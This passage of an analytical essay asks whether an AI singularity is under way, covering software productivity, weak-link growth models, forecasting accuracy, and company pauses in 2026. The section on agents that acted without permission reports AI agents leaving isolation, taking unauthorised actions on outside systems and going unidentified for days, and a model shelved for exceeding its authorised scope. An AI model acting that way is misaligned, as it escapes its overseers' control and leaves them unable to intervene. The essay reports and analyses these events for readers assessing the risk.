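| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review, combine and test the code. Anthropic's count of merged code measures a middle stage, so a large rise in that count is compatible with a much smaller rise in finished work.

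Demirer and colleagues then looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A larger share of new apps now fails to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are worse, or people have no more time to discover and use them, and the data can't show which. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar finding that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

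The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which never appears in an app store and is where AI laboratories would gain most. It also ends in early 2026, when the agents had been available for barely a year.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a much smaller effect. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the work of about 160,000 developers. In the data they released in January 2026, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised the amount of code developers contributed by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code must have replaced code people would have written anyway. The gains in the table are much larger, probably in part because agents do far more than the earlier assistants did.

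### Weak links

Heads of AI companies expect AI to transform growth within years, while some economists forecast that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes this gap largely to weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) gives the standard version of the argument. It models the economy as many tasks, all necessary, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. When machines take over a task, its output grows quickly and its price falls. People don't want unlimited amounts of it, so they spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever is still expensive. Farming is the classic case, since tractors made food abundant and farming's share of the economy shrank. Growth then depends on what is "essential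 and yet hard to improve".

The same reasoning explains how capital's share could stay well below 100% in an almost fully automated economy. Automating more tasks raises that share, while falling prices for automated goods lower it. If companies automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects can balance, and the economy grows at a steady rate with no singularity.

A formula from Demirer and colleagues shows how tight the limit is. If tasks that make up a share s of spending become free and unlimited, total output rises by a factor of at most

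(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity.

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.26 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

An industry that accounts for 2% of spending can therefore raise total output only slightly, even if AI makes its product free. But the formula limits the level of output, not how fast the economy reaches it. A tenfold rise over 30 years is growth of 8% a year, four times the historical rate. At the lowest elasticity in the table, the same automation would add only about 2.6% a year.

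Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, but they fitted it to the results of autocomplete, the oldest tool, which helps only with writing code. The estimate shows how strongly human work limited that tool. A tool that also reviewed and tested code well would remove some of those limits, even if the elasticity stayed the same.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the weak-link model to the whole US economy. They calculate that if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In their projections, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, projected income becomes infinite around 2060.

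The outcome depends on which of these patterns AI follows, and the model can't determine that. The historical data are uncertain too, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They also warn that their numbers may change. But even in their extreme case, growth takes more than three decades to explode, because the last few weak links hold it back until they are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the large gains to come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

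### Objections to the weak-link argument

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but expects few of them to involve human labour. Dementia care and sport may resist automation, but building more factories doesn't depend on them. The limits would be physical, such as energy.

This objection distinguishes growth in what machines produce from growth in GDP. Suppose machines ran mines, factories and power stations and doubled their output every year, while people still did the work of caring for one another. The price of manufactured goods would collapse, people would spend most of their income on care, and measured growth could remain modest. Nordhaus would say the economy had not reached a singularity, since he weights each product by what people pay for it. But anyone worried about losing control to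 machines would have good reason to track the machines' output instead.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) questions whether a low elasticity today is reassuring. In its model, growth can accelerate without limit even though labour and capital are hard to substitute for each other at any given moment. Production generates data, data makes machines better at more tasks, and the extra output pays for more machines. Data or capital alone would produce only finite growth, but together they remove the limit because machines eventually become good enough to replace people task by task. If the model is right, an economy could fail Nordhaus's tests for years while heading for a singularity.

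### What quiet statistics can rule out

New technologies take time to affect productivity figures. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow pointed out that companies were investing heavily in computers while productivity stayed sluggish. Productivity growth rose between the 1990s and the mid-2000s, then fell again. This delay supports the view that it is too early to look for AI's effects in the national accounts. But the rise was modest and temporary, so it gives no reason to expect a large delayed effect from AI.

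In Nordhaus's own simulation, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of the chart, even though the singularity is built into the equations from the start. An economy in the early decades of such a process would therefore fail the tests for productivity and wages, and only the slow rise in capital's share of income would distinguish it from an ordinary economy.

The simulation also leaves out self-improvement. As the Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth in the simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Good's intelligence explosion would raise that rate. Nordhaus expected people to have enough warning from the economy to prepare, but they would have much less time between the first signs and the singularity if self-improvement made capital improve by 20% a year, then 40%.

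The 2026 figures are therefore strong evidence against a singularity that has already changed the pace of economic life, but only weak evidence against a loop that has started inside a few companies. A hypothetical example shows how long such a loop could stay hidden. Suppose the companies with a loop make up 0.2% of the economy and triple their output every year, at constant prices. They add about 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first year, which is easy to miss, and 1.2 points in the second. They add about 3.5 points in the third year and about 10 in the fourth, which would be obvious. But if prices fall as fast as output rises, as they nearly did for computers, the companies' share of the economy may never grow much, and the loop could stay hidden in the statistics for far longer.

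## Whether humans can still predict and steer AI development

Vinge defined a singularity as the point where people's forecasts stop working, and the usual definition adds that people lose control. Neither had clearly happened by the end of November 2026. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but they have made much the same mistake each time. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in the late summer, so they can still stop at least part of their work.

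### Four years of forecasts

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that have known answers so far. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI achievements that later happened.

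| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' figures. But all four depended on language models improving, so this was closer to one large mistake than to four. Superforecasters overestimated progress in at least one other technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

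The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

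A later question avoids that weakness. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest tasks, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. At the time, the best model's limit was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' forecast implied that task length would double about every seven months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls forecasting six hours, which would require doubling about every four months.

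Almost everyone failed to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's panel was less pessimistic, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

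Some people expected too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. The first was wrong and the second was mostly wrong.

One-year forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey by the AI Digest. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

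| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score to 24% around the time of the survey. Even so, people who followed AI closely could predict benchmark scores a year ahead reasonably well, though they were much worse at predicting how much customers would pay.

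The AI Futures Project has twice graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% when averaging over individual predictions instead of categories. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly because it dropped some old predictions from the count. The group had wrongly expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and its largest error was greatly overestimating public concern about AI. The group may have graded itself generously, but few other scenarios from early 2025 were specific enough to grade.

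### Wrong forecasts and impossible forecasts

Todd's account of his forecasting errors suggests that the outcomes were predictable, but that he applied a poor rule to good information. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and he would have done better by extending it. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a program that extended existing trends, but that result covers all 38 questions, many of which were about things that change slowly.

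Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. A consistent error like this can be corrected, which wouldn't work if forecasting had become impossible. The correction may still stop working, since it depends on the next two years resembling the last two.

Foresight is much weaker over longer periods. People who did well on the tournament's short-term questions did not share a particular view about long-term risks. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. The scores are therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts for the 2030s to believe. But people have never been good at predicting that far ahead, and Vinge's singularity would require foresight to have got worse.

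The best evidence that people have got worse at predicting AI development comes from November. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more three months later. After METR's report on Anthropic, the group concluded that this had happened. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

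A forecast date that moves three years in three months is a poor basis for planning. But it moved because of a measured change in the speed of progress, and dates are very sensitive to speed. If a milestone is 45 points away on a capabilities index, models will reach it in three years at 15 points a year and in 18 months at 30. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz blames the forecasters more than the subject's unpredictability, saying they should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, when the companies described their own pace. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, August's forecasting model was less wrong than it now appears.

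Vinge's test is more complicated now that the forecaster can be a machine. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. About a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a given party won an election. Governments need conditional forecasts to steer AI. They have to know, for example, what would happen if they required a pause, and nobody has shown that people or machines can predict that well.

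### How far apart the forecasts are now

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
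| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same | A little under 50% in 2027 |

Part of this spread comes from the definitions, since a system could do AI research superbly and fail at much else, but part is real disagreement. The institute's panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Its experts gave an 80% chance of agreement that AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance of its coming by 2039, or roughly 20% overall. Lifland and colleagues use a higher standard of ability, outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks, yet give a 35–65% chance that AI will meet it before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and some experts would presumably answer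 differently now, but only a very large revision would close that gap.

The two groups also forecast under different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if companies go as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that won't show the forecast was wrong.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

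For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked where they thought the limits of foresight lay. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, found through publications, conference workshops and personal contacts, so those with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to accept. Claude sorted the interviews by position for the charts, and one author alone identified the themes, so the exact counts are uncertain.

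Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited compute. At least 11 must have done both, so people can consider the possibility a serious danger without thinking it likely. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement.

The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics, take over parts of research and eventually become an autonomous developer. Their predictions diverged beyond that point. One company researcher compared that point to an event horizon, because he couldn't see what a system that improved itself so quickly would look like. This is close to Vinge's idea, but it places the singularity in the future.

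The near-term part of the forecast has held up so far. The same researcher suggested that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away on METR's measure, which implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter. By March 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, more than three doublings above that starting point, though METR expects models to succeed only half the time on tasks that long.

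Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff had watched earlier objections fail and knew about results that outsiders had not seen. But they also work for firms that need investors, and people who already expect AI research to be automated are more likely to join those firms. Progress since the interviews supports the company researchers' view on coding and mathematics. It has not settled whether AI can choose good research ideas, which 15 of the 25 interviewees saw as a separate skill from carrying them out.

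Half of the 20 people who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release. If companies do this, outsiders will find it harder to forecast or influence progress.

### Agents that acted without permission

During tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on outside systems. Musk's July post about being in the singularity replied to a list of AI advances that included one such incident. Sidley told TechCentral that the singularity is sometimes defined as the point when AI "breaks free of our orbit". He said the incident made this "here and now" and that no regulation or export control would stop it.

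Crowcroft blames the incident on poor security. He told Live Science that isolating a program from the outside world is routine, and he helped design a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work safely on confidential data behind two firewalls. Marcus similarly thinks OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incident if they had been switched on.

Crowcroft explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next. A well-behaved employee wouldn't go through an unlocked door to finish a task faster. But the agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI could still shut them down. The incident therefore provides little evidence that machines have their own agenda, but it is good evidence that instructions don't reliably limit the means an agent uses.

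The delay is more worrying, because OpenAI took days to identify its own agent and nobody knew to intervene during that time. People can use an off switch effectively only if they know when it is needed. Anthropic has admitted to a similar weakness on a larger scale, saying it noticed a past acceleration in its research too late.

Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps were harmless. Anthropic's agents alone made more than a billion decisions in August, so the failure rate could be tiny, but there would still be far too many failures for people to examine one by one.

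People also mean different things by losing control. After METR's report, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observed that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Humans could lose control in the second sense while still being able to switch off every AI system.

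### Pauses and delays

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its first pause came in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that this pause would last until the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

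These decisions are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can stop. Companies gave up training time and a product launch, and the models could not prevent this. But each company decided for itself, mostly after something had already gone wrong, and no outsider could make it stop or decide when it could resume.

Shelving the model may also have delayed the series only briefly. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a weak source because it is an anonymous newsletter, reports that OpenAI has since classified a later version, Astra 6.2, as having High self-improvement capability, and dates OpenAI's documentation to 17 November. If that is right, the delay lasted weeks and did not stop the next version from being more capable at AI research.

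In his essay of 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and ETV Bharat reports that Altman supported the idea. METR was at Anthropic during those same weeks, documenting its acceleration. Evaluators could tell the public how fast a company is moving, but they couldn't make it slow down. Amodei can consistently ask everyone to slow down while declining to do it alone, but until others agree, Anthropic's conduct looks the same as that of a company that doesn't want to slow down.

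Calls to stop grew stronger after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think that companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Some people inside the companies had already reached similar conclusions, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

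### Whether competition makes the choice nominal

The size of a company's lead limits how long it can pause development without falling behind. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. A two-week pause would use up at least a quarter of the leader's lead, and a two-month pause could use up all of it. By August, the group estimated that the best Chinese models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, though it suspected the true gap was larger. If the American companies all paused together, they would have roughly that long before Chinese rivals caught up.

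These figures are rough, and a company that pauses training can keep working on ideas. Still, they suggest that a company can pause for weeks but may not be able to pause for more than a few months unless its rivals do too. Most of the pauses in 2026 were short enough for a company to sustain, so they don't show what would happen if safety required a year.

Investors add to the pressure, because a company that has sold its shares on the promise of faster progress will find it hard to announce that it has stopped. The Random Archivist quotes Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors to expect further acceleration over the next year because of self-improvement. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history.

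An enforceable agreement would remove much of this pressure, but the researchers in Field and colleagues' study were divided about whether fixed "red lines" could work. A vague limit, such as a ban on self-improvement, is hard to enforce because ordinary software tools already help to improve AI. A precise one, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger. One company researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Nearly all the researchers favoured greater transparency, which is easier to agree on partly because it doesn't require anyone to stop.

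### The case against slowing down

The strongest practical objection to a halt is Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone, which is that the least careful companies would then set the pace. Forcing those companies to stop too might require a degree of surveillance that some of the interviewed researchers considered unjustifiable. President Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. In his view, companies can deal with each problem as it arises.

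Delaying AI development also has drawbacks. If AI speeds up medical research, a delay means people will die waiting for treatments that would otherwise have been found sooner. A limit set too early could prohibit something harmless. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI might automate a lot of research and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

Zuckerberg's argument depends on companies noticing problems in time, which they have not always done. The objection about less careful rivals is strong against a pause by one firm but much weaker against a joint pause that each side can verify. The objection that delay would forgo benefits is harder to answer, because it depends on how soon the danger is likely to arrive. If the institute's experts are right about 2050, stopping in 2027 would sacrifice real benefits to avoid a distant danger. If Lifland and colleagues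 are right, waiting for firmer evidence could leave it too late for a pause to help. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of progress, which is a reason to give the early dates more weight than the median expert does, though not to treat them as settled. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under half, thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.
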